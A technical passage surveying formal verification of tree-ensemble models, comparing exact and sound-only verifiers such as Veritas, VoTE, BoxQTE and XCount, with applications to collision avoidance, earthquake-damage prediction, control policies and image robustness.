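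One experiment compared BoxQTE with a method that cuts the region in two wherever it finds a counterexample. Both could run up to 17 tasks at once, on ensembles of 50 trees of depth 3. Within ten minutes, BoxQTE found the exact answer to all 25 problems, while the cutting method finished between 5 and 9 of them, depending on how it chose the cuts. Cutting at the ensemble's own thresholds was faster on some of the easier problems, such as one that took 5 seconds instead of 34. The two methods also use the solver differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in results comes from how they divide the problem.

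### Dividing a proof by tree

Kumar used an SMT solver to prove that an XGBoost model of 100 trees is monotone in ground acceleration by checking each tree separately. The 100 queries took 0.6 seconds in total, while a direct query, which has to compare two copies of the whole ensemble, took 480 seconds. The 800-fold speedup came from dividing the proof alone, and the 100 queries could also run in parallel.

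The proof is valid because a sum of non-decreasing functions is also non-decreasing. However, the method is sound but not complete. Suppose one tree gives 3 for x1 ≤ 5 and 0 otherwise, and a second gives 0 for x1 ≤ 5 and 3 otherwise. Their sum is always 3, so the ensemble is monotone, but the first tree fails its check. Kumar's model was a favourable case because XGBoost had imposed monotonicity while building the trees.

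Dividing the work by tree usually sacrifices completeness, because an exact search has to account for how the trees interact. The large-spread ensembles in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* are an exception under the ℓ∞ norm. Their per-tree bound is exact, so a complete verifier can divide the work by tree, which is the simplest parallel design.

### Uneven pieces and memory

When an exact verifier splits a region among cores, it is hard to predict which parts will be slow. Devos and colleagues searched for two people who differ only in sex but whom a 30-tree income model places in opposite classes, each with a probability of at least p. The solver found such pairs easily for p up to 0.8 and proved that none exist above 0.85. Between those values, it had no answer after 20 minutes. If one part of the region is this hard, the other cores finish early and sit idle unless the verifier divides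 that part again.

BoxQTE splits tasks into smaller ones while it runs. Each time a task finds a solution, it adds a constraint that excludes that solution from the rest of the search, and the growing formula slows the solver down. BoxQTE splits a task once it has more than 100 of these constraints. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, the tool finished all 15 problems with this feature. Without it, the tool finished only 12, and the average time rose from 129 to 211 seconds.

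The order of the tasks affected early results more than total time. BoxQTE keeps a lower and an upper bound on the share it is calculating, and processing the largest boxes first narrows the gap between them sooner. On one problem, the gap after 250 seconds was 0.014 with this order and 0.605 without it.

Memory can also limit how many cores a verifier can use. VoTE's peak memory on the 75-tree forest rose only from 68 MB on one core to 104 MB on 32, about 1 MB per extra core. Silva's single-core peak was about 51 GB, so 32 copies would need 1.6 terabytes if they all peaked at once. The machines in the experiment had at most 384 GiB, enough for seven or eight copies, so Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani left Silva out of the parallel experiment.

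### Graphics processors

A graphics processor (GPU) performs the same simple operation on thousands of pieces of data at once. The per-tree bound should suit a GPU because a program could compare every leaf box with the region at the same time and keep the largest value in each tree. Exact search is less regular and would probably gain less. Nobody appears to have published a GPU verifier for tree ensembles, so there are no measured speedups for either kind of verifier.

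The closest results concern problems other than verifying tree ensembles. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, present a sound verifier for neural networks and report that it can prove robustness for significantly larger networks than earlier tools could. *An Exact Junction-Tree Extended Formulation for Optimal Classification Trees* (2026) deals with training the best possible single tree for a dataset. In the 38 of 44 settings that all three finished, eight cores were on average 4.4 times as fast as one on identical lists of subproblems, and a GPU was 9.8 times as fast. The lists were fixed in advance, so these figures leave out the work of deciding which subproblems to solve.

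### How many more trees can 32 cores handle?

If each added tree doubles the running time, a perfect speedup on 32 cores allows only five more trees in the same time, because 2⁵ = 32. A perfect speedup on 1,024 cores allows only ten more.

More generally, if each added tree multiplies the running time by r, then N cores allow log N / log r more trees in the same time. In Silva's Sensorless runs, the time grew by an average of 40% per tree at depth 5 and 66% at depth 7, so 32 cores would allow about ten and seven more trees, respectively. The per-tree bound's running time grows linearly with the number of trees, so 32 cores could in principle handle 32 times as many trees of the same size.

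In VoTE's MNIST results, doubling the number of trees increased the running time by a larger factor than using 32 cores reduced it. On one core, VoTE took 3 seconds for a forest of 25 trees of depth 5 and 1,234 seconds for a forest of 50 trees of the same depth. With 32 cores, the larger forest took 84 seconds, still 28 times as long as the smaller one took on one core.

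## Can bounds and exact search be combined?

An exact search on a large ensemble often runs out of time or memory, even with many cores, but any valid bounds it has kept along the way are still usable. An anytime verifier maintains an upper and a lower bound on the ensemble's largest output and narrows the gap between them as it runs. The main example for tree ensembles is Veritas, which Devos and colleagues presented at ICML 2021.

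### How Veritas searches

Veritas builds reachable combinations of leaves one tree at a time, starting from an empty list. To extend a list, it makes one new list for each leaf of the next tree whose box overlaps the region shared by the boxes of the leaves already on the list. Devos and colleagues prove that the lists with one leaf from every tree are exactly the ensemble's reachable combinations.

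Making every list would take far too long, so Veritas uses A*, a standard search algorithm that always extends the partial solution with the highest score. The score of a list s is

g(s) + h(s),

where g(s) is the sum of the leaf values on the list and h(s) estimates what the remaining trees will add. For each remaining tree, h takes the largest leaf value that an input in the list's shared region can still reach. The leaf that the tree eventually contributes must be one of those, so h never underestimates. For the empty list, the score is the per-tree bound.

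On the small ensemble, with the full square as the region, the search goes as follows:

| Step | List extended | New lists, with g + h | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | empty list: 0 + 7 | 7 |
| Add Tree 1 | empty list | x1 ≤ 5: 3 + 1; x1 > 5: 0 + 4 | 4 |
| Add Tree 2 | x1 ≤ 5 | x1 ≤ 5: 3 + 1 | 4 |
| Add Tree 3 | x1 ≤ 5 | x1 ≤ 5, x2 ≤ 5: 4 + 0; x1 ≤ 5, x2 > 5: 3 + 0 | 4 |

The upper bound falls from 7 to 4 after one extension, because each new list rules out a 3 from either Tree 1 or Tree 2. Veritas ends with a complete list whose output is 4. No other list has a higher score, so 4 is the maximum, and Veritas never has to extend the list for x1 > 5.

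The search can settle an output limit even sooner. It proves f ≤ 5 after the first extension, when the highest score drops to 4. It refutes f ≤ 3 once the complete list appears, and any point in that list's box, such as (2, 2), is a counterexample.

### What an early stop leaves

Every reachable combination that Veritas has not yet completed starts with one of the lists still waiting to be extended, and that list's score is at least as high as the combination's output. The highest score is therefore a sound upper bound whenever the search stops, even if it stops because it runs out of memory.

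A lower bound requires a complete list, and plain A* can take a long time to produce one because short lists have optimistic scores. Veritas also searches with the score g + εh, where ε is between 0 and 1 (and is not the perturbation size). Shrinking h favours longer lists. With ε = 0.5, the two lists that tied at 4 in the example score 3.5 and 2, so the search goes straight to the box that contains (2, 2). Each complete list gives a real input, whose output is a lower bound on the maximum. Veritas then raises ε and continues from the lists it already has.

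The complete list also gives an upper bound, because the true maximum is at most its output divided by ε. In the example, this bound is 4/0.5 = 8, which is looser than the per-tree bound. The rule requires non-negative partial sums g, so boosted trees with negative leaf values would first have to be shifted upwards. Devos and colleagues mainly use this search to find inputs quickly. They prefer the upper bounds from plain A*, which they found to converge faster and more smoothly.

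The same method can maximise the difference between two outputs, so it can be used to check monotonicity and fairness. Veritas keeps a list for each of the two inputs and extends them in turn. It can also handle some constraints that are not boxes, by discarding any list that no longer contains a permitted input. In one example, a model of 100 trees of depth 10 predicted a YouTube video's views from the words in its title and description. Devos and colleagues asked which few extra words would raise the prediction most. For a video with the words "epic" and "challenge", adding "album", "video" and "remix" raised the predicted views by almost five orders of magnitude.

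### Results by tree depth

The 2020 version of the paper compares Veritas with the clique merging of Chen and colleagues on 2,160 random problems for each of four datasets. Each problem was to find the maximum output of an XGBoost model under random limits on the features, which left between 10% and nearly all of the leaves reachable. The breakdown by size covers ensembles of 25 to 200 trees. Both methods had 30 seconds and 4 GB of memory per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved exactly, with Veritas first and merging second.

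| Depth | California housing | Covertype | Higgs | Allstate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 / 66 | 93 / 43 | 78 / 27 | 68 / 21 |
| 4 | 100 / 45 | 98 / 26 | 53 / 15 | 49 / 11 |
| 5 | 99 / 36 | 93 / 17 | 37 / 8 | 31 / 4 |
| 6 | 96 / 26 | 79 / 7 | 21 / 1 | 19 / 1 |
| 7 | 90 / 23 | 68 / 6 | 17 / 1 | 20 / 0 |
| 8 | 90 / 13 | 51 / 1 | 8 / 0 | 5 / 0 |

Veritas solved three to five times as many problems as merging on each dataset, but at depth 8 it still failed to solve more than 90% of the Higgs and Allstate problems. Adding trees also reduced the share solved, which on Allstate fell from 86% with 25 trees to 10% with 200. California housing was the easiest dataset, probably because it has only 10 features, while Allstate has 130.

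For the unsolved problems, Devos and colleagues measured the gap between the two bounds as a share of the upper bound. Veritas's gap was at most 50% in more than 95% of cases on three datasets and in 69% on Higgs. Merging's gap was that small in only 3% to 11% of cases. A 50% gap is still wide, since the maximum could lie anywhere between 4 and 8, for example. The gaps grew with tree depth and the number of trees.

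Veritas matched the best upper bound that merging reached, and did so faster than merging in 90% of cases on Higgs and 98% on the other datasets. It was more than 1,000 times faster in 15% to 25% of cases.

Robustness checks are easier because they cover only a small region of the input space. On an MNIST model with 50 trees of depth 5 per digit, Veritas found a tighter upper bound than merging in all 12,600 calculations. The tighter bounds improved the guaranteed distance to a counterexample in only 15.5% of the searches, and in the rest the two methods gave the same distance. Veritas also proved that its distance was optimal in 99% of the searches, which merging can do only if it runs to completion.

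The 2020 experiments did not time MILP. The conference version states that Veritas is typically an order of magnitude faster than exact approaches at checking robustness. Multiplying Veritas's speedup over merging by merging's speedup over MILP would be misleading, because the two comparisons used different models and different measures of time.

### The error in comparing classes two at a time

An ordinary attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, but a targeted attack succeeds only if one particular class outscores all the others on the same input. Verifiers built for two classes usually check this one pair at a time. If the target is class 0, they check whether it can outscore class 1 somewhere in the region, then whether it can outscore class 2, and so on.

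Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024), in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, prove that a "yes" for every pair does not mean that an attack exists, because the answers may come from different inputs. Their example is a forest of three trees with these total scores:

| Age | Height | BMI | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 175 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 18 |
| 32 | 201 | 20 | 16 | 20 | 8 |

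Class 0 outscores class 1 for the shorter person and outscores class 2 for the taller one, but it does not have the highest score for either. In this forest, class 0 can outscore class 1 only at heights below 200 and can outscore class 2 only at heights of 200 or more, so no input can be classified as class 0.

In symbols, with s_c(x) for the score of class c, an attack exists when

max over x of min over c ≠ 0 of (s₀(x) − s_c(x)) > 0.

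The pairwise method is a sound but incomplete test for targeted attacks. It swaps the order of the maximum and the minimum, which can make the result larger but never smaller. A "no" for any pair therefore proves that the target class cannot win, but a "yes" for every pair can be a false alarm.

Ordinary robustness does not have this problem. The original class loses exactly when some rival outscores it, so finding one rival that can do so gives an attack, and showing that none can proves robustness. VeriGB's class-by-class check is therefore still valid. The paper's introduction describes the errors as affecting robustness checking in general, but its experiments test targeted attacks.

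Those experiments covered about 136,000 questions on seven datasets. On the six real datasets, the pairwise answers were inconclusive for 7% to 30% of the questions about boosted trees and 9% to 27% of those about forests. In some of these cases an attack exists, but none of the inputs found for the pairs achieves it. Treating every inconclusive case as an attack would give the wrong answer to 0% to 16% of the questions about boosted trees and 6% to 21% of those about forests.

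The repair keeps Veritas's search but changes the score. It adds up the largest leaf value still reachable in each tree for the target class, and the smallest for each rival. The score is the target's total minus the highest rival total, so it never underestimates the target's best possible lead. If the score is zero or less, the target class cannot win in that part of the region. Once each tree has only one reachable leaf, the score is the exact lead. Swapping maxima and minima in the formula gives related checks, such as whether a class can ever be ranked last.

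For boosted trees, the repaired search was slower than the pairwise checks. On MNIST, it averaged 0.84 seconds per question, while the pairwise checks together took less than 0.01 seconds. With ten classes, each pair of classes involves only a fifth of the trees. For forests, every pair involves all the trees, and the two methods took about the same time on MNIST (1.09 and 1.13 seconds).

### A staged procedure

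A verifier can run its cheapest methods first and save exact search for the cases they leave open:

1. Compute a cheap bound, such as the per-tree bound or a merged one. This can prove the property. If the bound is too loose, the case usually stays open.
2. Search for a counterexample with random inputs, an attack tool or Veritas's relaxed search, and run the deployed model on each candidate. This can refute the property, but a failed search proves nothing.
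3. Run a complete verifier on the remaining cases, with a time limit. This can prove or refute the property. If time runs out, the answer is "unknown", and an anytime verifier also returns its bounds.

The procedure can wrongly return "safe" only if there is an error in the fast bound or the complete verifier, because the counterexample search never returns "safe". With no time limit, the procedure is complete.

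On the small ensemble, the fast bound proves f ≤ 7 immediately. It cannot settle f ≤ 3, but f exceeds 3 on 45% of the square, so five random inputs have about a 95% chance of including a counterexample. Only f ≤ 5 needs the exact search, which proves it after one extension.

Nobody appears to have published how many cases each of these stages settles on a large ensemble. The closest evidence comes from the multiclass experiments, where a quick pairwise check settled 91% of the questions for boosted trees on MNIST but only about 70% on a dataset of printed letters with 26 classes, leaving the rest for the full search.

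A fast bound can settle most inputs and still save little time. In Silva's run on 25 boosted trees of depth 7, the easiest 90% of inputs took 1% of the total time, so a bound that settled all of them would have saved at most that 1%. It would help much more with a solver that is slow on nearly every input.

Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, use another combination of approximation and exact search to verify ensembles that choose actions. They group the system's states according to whether a few conditions hold. For each action and each pair of groups, Veritas decides whether the first group contains a state where the ensemble chooses that action and the action leads to the second group. If no chain of such steps connects a starting state to an unsafe one, the policy is safe. A chain that does connect them may be one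 the policy can never follow, because consecutive steps can depend on different states in the same group. In that case, the method adds conditions to split the groups and tries again.

Checking whether an action can outscore every other action is the same kind of problem as checking whether a targeted attack is possible. Pairwise checks would still be sound, but they could add steps that never occur and require more splitting. Jain and colleagues also ran their method with Z3 and Gurobi in place of Veritas, and Veritas did better on all but the smallest problems.

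### How much of the region violates the property?

One counterexample does not show how widespread the violations are. BoxQTE, by Zhao and colleagues, bounds the share of the input space in which a fairness or robustness property holds, and the bounds are valid even if it stops early.

Suppose BoxQTE measures how much of the small ensemble's square is robust when each feature can change by up to 0.5 and the class is "high" for f > 2. It checks one box at a time, and the table groups the boxes by x1:

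| Boxes checked so far | Area checked | Area not robust | Bounds on the robust share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 5 | 50 | 5 | 45% to 95% |
| x1 ≤ 6 | 60 | 15 | 45% to 85% |
| all | 100 | 20 | 80% |

The lower bound counts every unchecked input as a violation, and the upper bound counts none of them. Both bounds are certain if the solver is correct, and they meet when the last box has been checked. BoxQTE can also exclude inputs on which the model's confidence is low. It then assumes the model is confident on an input until it has shown otherwise, which keeps both bounds valid.

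On a credit dataset, BoxQTE found that changing age could alter the decision for only 0.04% of the input space. Black-box testing tools, which only run the model on chosen inputs, have trouble with such small regions. The best of four such tools found 1,930 unfair inputs in an hour, while BoxQTE mapped the unfair region and drew almost a million examples from it in 32 seconds. The 0.04% figure is calculated as if all inputs were equally likely, so the share of actual applicants affected may differ.

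XCount, by Naik and colleagues, gives a probabilistic guarantee instead. It counts the cells created by the ensemble's thresholds in which changing the chosen features can move the output by more than a set amount. If C is the true count and Ĉ the estimate, the guarantee is

(1 − ε)C ≤ Ĉ ≤ (1 + ε)C with probability at least 1 − δ.

The experiments used ε = δ = 0.1, for an error of at most 10% with 90% confidence.

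XCount counts the sensitive cells separately for each possible change to the chosen features. The same cell can turn up under several changes, so adding the counts would overestimate the total. XCount therefore keeps a random sample of the cells found so far, in which each cell appears p times on average. When it processes another change, it removes that change's cells from the sample and samples them again at the same rate. If the sample grows too large (about 6,600 cells with these settings), XCount halves p and drops each entry with probability one half. The final estimate is the sample size divided by p.

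As printed, the algorithm does not meet its guarantee for small counts, because it draws a random number of samples even when p is 1. If exactly two cells are sensitive and it draws two samples on average, it returns zero about 14% of the time, more than the 10% that δ = 0.1 allows. Counting small sets exactly would fix this, and the software may already do so. In the experiments, 99% of the estimates that Naik and colleagues could compare with an exact count were within 10% of it.

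They suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. With ε = 0.1, the estimate would have to be 0.9% or less to show, at the stated confidence, that a model meets this requirement. XCount also counts cells without regard to their size. On the small ensemble, the property f ≥ 1 fails in one of the six cells (17%) but in only 5% of the square's area.

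The tests covered 3,194 problems on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6, and each change could cross only one threshold. XCount solved 1,552 of them within 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory, while the best general-purpose counting tool solved 721. On ensembles with more than 400 different thresholds, XCount finished fewer than half of the problems.

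## Which guarantee have safety applications needed?

Engineers need soundness whenever they rely on a "safe" verdict. Completeness has mattered most when they needed counterexamples to reject or repair a model, and when one undecided case could block a much larger proof. Four published applications show the difference, though all are research studies, not certification projects.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

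An early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, stored its advice in a large lookup table. Each entry gave a score for every possible advisory in one situation, and the system issued the advisory with the lowest score. The choices were "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn left or right. Researchers had already compressed the table into 45 neural networks, each covering a separate part of the input space. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained boosted trees to imitate the networks and checked ten properties from an earlier study of the networks.

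The original training data is not public, so Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani drew two million random inputs for each part of the space and recorded the network's advice. The networks violate some of the properties, so the researchers tested every sample and replaced any that broke one. They trained each model on half of the samples, using 200 trees of depth 10. All the models were more than 95% accurate on the other half.

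Some properties apply to nearly all the models and others to only one:

| Property | Models that passed | Models that failed | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0 | about 1 s |
| 2 | 36 | 4 | about 1 s |
| 3 | 42 | 0 | about 1 s |
| 4 | 42 | 0 | about 1 s |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | about 1 s |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | about 1 s |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | about 30 s |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | about 10 min |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | about 1 s |
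| 10 | 1 | 0 | about 1 s |

The 45 models form one system, which satisfies a property only if every relevant model does. The system therefore failed four of the ten properties, although the training data contained no violations of them. Violations can still occur because a leaf gives the same output throughout its box, including the parts between training samples. The models also disagreed with the networks on up to 5% of the held-out samples.

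Each model can have up to 204,800 leaves, yet most checks took about a second on one core. The small number of inputs probably helped, since the original networks take only five.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani call the ten properties "sanity checks" that are too few for a complete safety argument. They used the results to show that VoTE can handle varied requirements and did not approve or repair any model.

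A sound-only verifier would normally have returned "unknown" for the seven failed checks, leaving engineers unable to tell whether those models were faulty or just hard to verify. A fast bound might often have been enough for the 168 checks that passed, but the study does not report how many VoTE settled with its first bound. The first bound probably did not settle Property 8, because its proof took ten minutes, which suggests that VoTE had to split the region many times.

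### Earthquake damage and the repair of a model

Kumar used verification to guide changes to a model. The models predict lateral spreading from four features, and Kumar wrote four requirements for them:

- Groundwater: the model never predicts spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 metres.
- Shaking: stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk.
- Distance: the model never predicts spreading more than 2.5 km from a free face when shaking is below 0.35 g.
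- Flat ground: the model meets the distance requirement wherever the slope is below 0.1%.

The flat-ground requirement follows from the distance requirement. Kumar included it to see whether violations persist where spreading is least likely.

Besides XGBoost models, the study covers explainable boosting machines (EBMs). These also learn by boosting, but they add up functions of only one or two features each, which makes them easier to inspect. Kumar checked five models formally:

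| Model | Accuracy | Groundwater | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 82.5% | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| XGBoost, monotone in three features | 69.3% | violated | proved | violated | violated |
| EBM, unconstrained | 80.1% | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| EBM, monotone in shaking | 70.5% | violated | proved | violated | violated |
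| EBM, monotone in all four features | 67.2% | violated | proved | proved | proved |

The unconstrained XGBoost model has 100 trees of depth 5, with 2,380 leaves in total. The SMT solver Z3 found a counterexample to each requirement within a second. The EBMs took longer because their formulas have about 26,000 terms, and the slowest query ran for 22 minutes.

Kumar calls the procedure a verify-fix-verify loop. The first round showed that the unconstrained model violated every requirement, so Kumar retrained it to be monotone in groundwater depth, distance and shaking. The second round proved the shaking requirement but found new counterexamples to the other three. One was a site with groundwater at 5.014 metres and a free face 11 metres away, where the short distance outweighed the deep groundwater. Monotonicity could not prevent this because it controls the direction of each feature's effect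 but not its size.

A sound-only verifier would probably have returned "unknown" for the three violated requirements in both rounds. Kumar could not have told whether the constraints had failed or the bound was too loose, and might have kept retraining a model that was already correct or stopped with one that was not. For example, the groundwater counterexample for the last EBM in the table has a predicted probability of 50.3%, barely on the wrong side of 50%.

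### Violations that testing missed

An engineer can also look for counterexamples by running the model on many inputs. For the distance requirement, Kumar evaluated the unconstrained XGBoost model on a grid with 200 values per feature. The grid had 1.6 billion points, of which 32.6 million were in the region the requirement covers. This search found no violation in 184 seconds, while Z3 found one in 0.19 seconds.

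The violations lie between 2.500 and 2.505 km from a free face, on ground with a slope below 0.05%. Neighbouring grid points are about 0.017 km apart in distance, so none fell inside this strip.

Violations of the shaking requirement were much easier to find. Kumar trained 33 variants, with XGBoost ensembles of 20 to 100 trees and depths of 3 to 9, and tested each on 120 site profiles by increasing the shaking and checking how the output changed. Every unconstrained XGBoost variant failed on all 120 profiles. The test was enough to reject these models without a solver, but passing it did not prove that the constrained variants were monotone.

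One counterexample can also understate how serious a problem is. The solver's first groundwater counterexample, at 5.001 metres with a predicted probability of 52%, looks like a small error at the boundary. But at another site, with groundwater at 5.65 metres, the model predicted spreading with 91% probability. The model also failed at all six other thresholds Kumar tried between 3 and 6 metres, so the exact choice of 5 metres did not cause the failure.

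For the site at 5.65 metres, Kumar also ran SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among the features. SHAP ranked groundwater depth last among the four features. An engineer who looked only at that explanation would have seen a steep site with strong shaking and had little reason to doubt the prediction.

### What the repairs cost

Across all 33 variants, the unconstrained models were 74% to 84% accurate and the constrained ones 67% to 71%. Because 58% of the sites in the dataset did not spread, a model that always predicted "no spreading" would be about 58% accurate. The most compliant EBM is only about 9 percentage points better.

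Most of the loss came from the shaking requirement. Making the EBM monotone in shaking alone lowered its accuracy by 9.6 points, and constraining the other three features lowered it by another 3.3. This may be because the four features leave out soil properties. If the sites with the strongest shaking happened to have firmer soil, an unconstrained model could use shaking as a rough sign of soil type.

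The other three requirements each forbid one prediction in a fixed region, so software around the model could enforce them by overriding its output there. Kumar mentions such clamping as a future extension but does not test it. Adding it to the monotone XGBoost model would satisfy all four requirements. Each override applies either at every level of shaking or only when shaking is weak, so the output would still never fall as shaking increases. Accuracy would stay close to 69%, because few sites are in the affected regions.

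However, an override does not improve the model just outside those regions. The unconstrained model predicts spreading at 2.501 km because the outputs of its trees sum to a wrong prediction where data is sparse, and there is no reason to trust it much more at 2.499 km.

### Control policies that act many times

A robustness check covers one decision, but a policy makes a long series of them, and each one changes the situation for the next. To prove that the system never reaches an unsafe state, a verifier has to account for every action the ensemble could output in every state the system might reach.

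The method of Jain and colleagues groups states by a set of yes-or-no conditions. Ten conditions give up to 1,024 groups and about a million ordered pairs of groups, and the verifier may need at least one query for each pair and each action. It can skip groups that the system cannot reach from the start, but every refinement adds conditions and can double the number of groups.

The queries are also harder than ordinary robustness checks because each involves the current state, the next state and the rule that connects them, such as y − x = 3. Veritas accepts only boxes as input regions, so Jain and colleagues express these rules as extra trees, which subtract a large penalty from the action's score if the two values break the rule, so that the action cannot win. If x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 10, 113 of the 121 pairs break this rule and each needs its own tree, whereas the policies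 themselves had only 5 to 30 trees. Jain and colleagues prove that the new query has a solution exactly when the original one does, so the translation preserves completeness.

If the verifier cannot settle a query, it has to assume that the transition is possible in order to stay sound. Otherwise, it might miss a path to an unsafe state and wrongly report the policy as safe. A sound-only verifier can therefore handle these queries, but each "unknown" adds a transition that the real policy may never take.

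Suppose a controller accelerates only when the output of the small ensemble exceeds 5. It never accelerates, because the true maximum is 4. With all the states in one group, the per-tree bound is 7, so the verifier has to allow for acceleration. If accelerating could lead to a crash, this one inconclusive answer would block the proof for the whole policy. Splitting the group at x1 = 5 would rule out acceleration, because the bound is 4 on each side.

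If a verifier returns "unknown" for one test image, only that image is left undecided, and the robustness percentage barely changes. In a proof about a policy, ten undecided queries out of 10,000 could be enough to connect a starting state to an unsafe one.

### Results for policies

One of Jain and colleagues' test problems is based on logistics at Airbus. Aircraft parts arrive by transport plane in one order and the factory needs them in another, so the policy must store some on racks. A state is unsafe if every rack is full. The verifier proved several tree policies safe within seconds, while the check of the neural network those policies had learned from timed out after 12 hours.

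In another problem, a robot must avoid driving into a wall. An earlier study had checked only whether the robot would move forward while directly in front of an obstacle. Jain and colleagues started the robot several steps away and checked whether it would ever collide. Their model of the robot's sensors is approximate and allows some readings that could not occur in reality. A proof of safety still holds for the real robot, but an unsafe path found in the model may be impossible for it, even if the verifier handles every query exactly.

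Schubert and Höller track exact sets of states instead of groups, and for some policies their search needed as many as 166 steps. A verifier that used only quick bounds to find the policy's choices would have to follow every action the policy might choose. This would add extra states, which would lead to more at the next step, and the error could keep growing.

Their benchmark has 30 policies, with up to 30 trees and depths of up to 15. Together, the different versions of the search settled 29 of them within 12 hours and 4 GB of memory, proving 28 safe and one unsafe. The best single version settled 27, and the method of Jain and colleagues settled 26. On one policy that both verified, with 30 trees of depth 8, they took about 24 minutes and 3.4 hours, respectively.

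The remaining policy has 20 trees of depth 8 and arranges eight blocks. Schubert and Höller showed that it has no unsafe path of up to 28 steps, but could not complete the proof. For the other three policies with eight blocks, the search needed 38 to 79 steps to finish, so a full proof for this one would probably need many more than 28. The partial result would still be useful if the system always stopped after 28 actions.

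### Rotated and rescaled images

A complete verifier can exactly decide a property that differs slightly from the one the engineer wanted to check. *Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles against Real-World Composite Geometric Perturbations* (Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2023) studies image classifiers that must handle images that have been rotated, scaled or shifted, combined with a change in lighting. Its motivating example is a car's camera, which may capture a road sign at an angle on a banked road, with reflections making parts of the sign lighter or darker.

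VoTE needs a box as its input region, so the method builds one around each image. For rotations of handwritten digits, the procedure is:

1. Rotate the image to 1,001 angles between 0° and 10°.
2. For each pixel, record the lowest and highest brightness over all these angles.
3. Lower the minimum by 2 levels and raise the maximum by 3, to allow for changes in lighting.
4. Use the resulting intervals as the sides of the box.

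For example, a pixel that takes the values 6, 2, 3, 1 and 4 has a range of 1 to 6. If the lighting can change it by one level either way, its interval is 0 to 7.

The box also contains many images that no rotation can produce, because its pixels can change independently, while a rotation changes them together. For example, part of a line could fade at its old position without appearing at the new one.

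The small ensemble shows how this can cause a false alarm. Suppose an input moves in a straight line from (4, 6) to (7, 3), so that x1 + x2 is always 10. The output is at least 1 everywhere on this line. The smallest box around the line is [4, 7] × [3, 6], which also contains (5.5, 5.5), where the output is 0. Replacing the line with this box loses completeness before verification starts. A complete verifier will correctly report that f ≥ 1 fails in the box, but the counterexample is not on the line.

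Dividing the line into shorter pieces solves the problem here. With cuts at x1 = 5 and x1 = 6, the boxes are [4, 5] × [5, 6], [5, 6] × [4, 5] and [6, 7] × [3, 4], and f is at least 1 in all of them. Similarly, an engineer could check ten one-degree boxes instead of one ten-degree box.

### Reading the results for rotations

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani trained small ensembles on data that included randomly rotated digits, then ran VoTE on 10,000 test images. The largest boosted model, with 20 trees of depth 5, was 91.6% accurate, and VoTE proved that 20.2% of the images were both correctly classified and stable. For a forest of the same size, the figures were 83.2% and 1.4%. In a similar experiment with handwritten letters rescaled by up to 10%, the largest boosted model was 71.6% accurate, but VoTE proved only 0.1% of the images correct and stable. Each model took less than five minutes to check.

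Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani conclude that the models cannot handle these perturbations. Their results do not establish this, because a model that fails somewhere in a box may still classify every rotated version of the image correctly. For rotations, 20.2% is therefore a lower bound on the share of robust images. Running the model on the 1,001 rotated images would give an upper bound, since any change of class there would be a real counterexample.

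Sampling the angles could also make a proof unsound, because a pixel might go outside its recorded range between two samples. Rotated pixels are usually computed from their four neighbours by bilinear interpolation. With this method, each pixel in a 28 × 28 image differs by at most about 0.6 brightness levels from its value at the nearest sampled angle. A proof therefore covers every angle in the range if the allowed change in lighting is reduced by one level.

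The experiment with letters used only 201 scale factors. By the same calculation, the difference near the edge of the image can reach about 4 levels, which is more than the allowance for lighting. Few letters are likely to contain such an extreme case, but strictly speaking, a "stable" verdict there covers only the sampled sizes. Finer steps or a wider margin would correct this.

### Approving, rejecting and repairing a model

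Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani write that a safety argument needs a guarantee, or at least a way to recognise when none is available. A sound-only verifier provides both. If it proves every required property, engineers have the evidence they need from verification, and a complete verifier would add nothing for that model. If it returns "unknown", they know they still need other evidence.

Completeness helps most with approval when engineers cannot easily replace the model, or when many cases must all succeed, as with policies.

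Engineers can reject a model with one real counterexample, and the method that finds it does not have to be sound or complete. Simple tests were enough for Kumar's shaking requirement, but not for the distance requirement.

Engineers repairing a model need counterexamples to identify what to change and a proof to know when to stop. A sound-only verifier can provide the proof and a separate search can find the counterexamples, so a complete verifier is not always necessary. But if the verifier returns "unknown" and the search finds nothing, engineers cannot tell whether to retrain the model or try a better verifier.

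In all of these tasks, the input region should contain everything that can happen in use and as little else as possible.

### What aviation guidance asks of a verifier

DO-333, published in 2011, is the aviation industry's guidance on using formal methods to verify airborne software. It supplements DO-178C, the main software standard. Applicants are expected to justify that each formal analysis method is sound, but they don't have to show that it is complete. The methods covered include abstract interpretation, which often raises false alarms.

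A companion document, DO-330, covers tool qualification, which means showing that a tool is reliable enough for its role. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it replaces, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody checks its output. The amount of evidence required depends on how engineers use the tool and how critical the software is.

Because counterexamples are easy to check, engineers could use an unqualified tool to find faults in a tree ensemble. To rely on "safe" verdicts, they would need a qualified verifier, or one that produces proof certificates for a smaller, qualified program to check.

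A sound-only verifier is not necessarily much simpler than a complete one, so it may not be much easier to qualify. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani list the qualification of complex verification tools among the obstacles to using formal methods, and attribute the difficulty largely to the expressiveness of programming languages. Tree ensembles avoid much of this problem because they consist of comparisons and additions. VoTE's complete algorithm adds only a short recursive function to its bound computation, and both are far smaller than general-purpose solvers such as Z3 and Gurobi.

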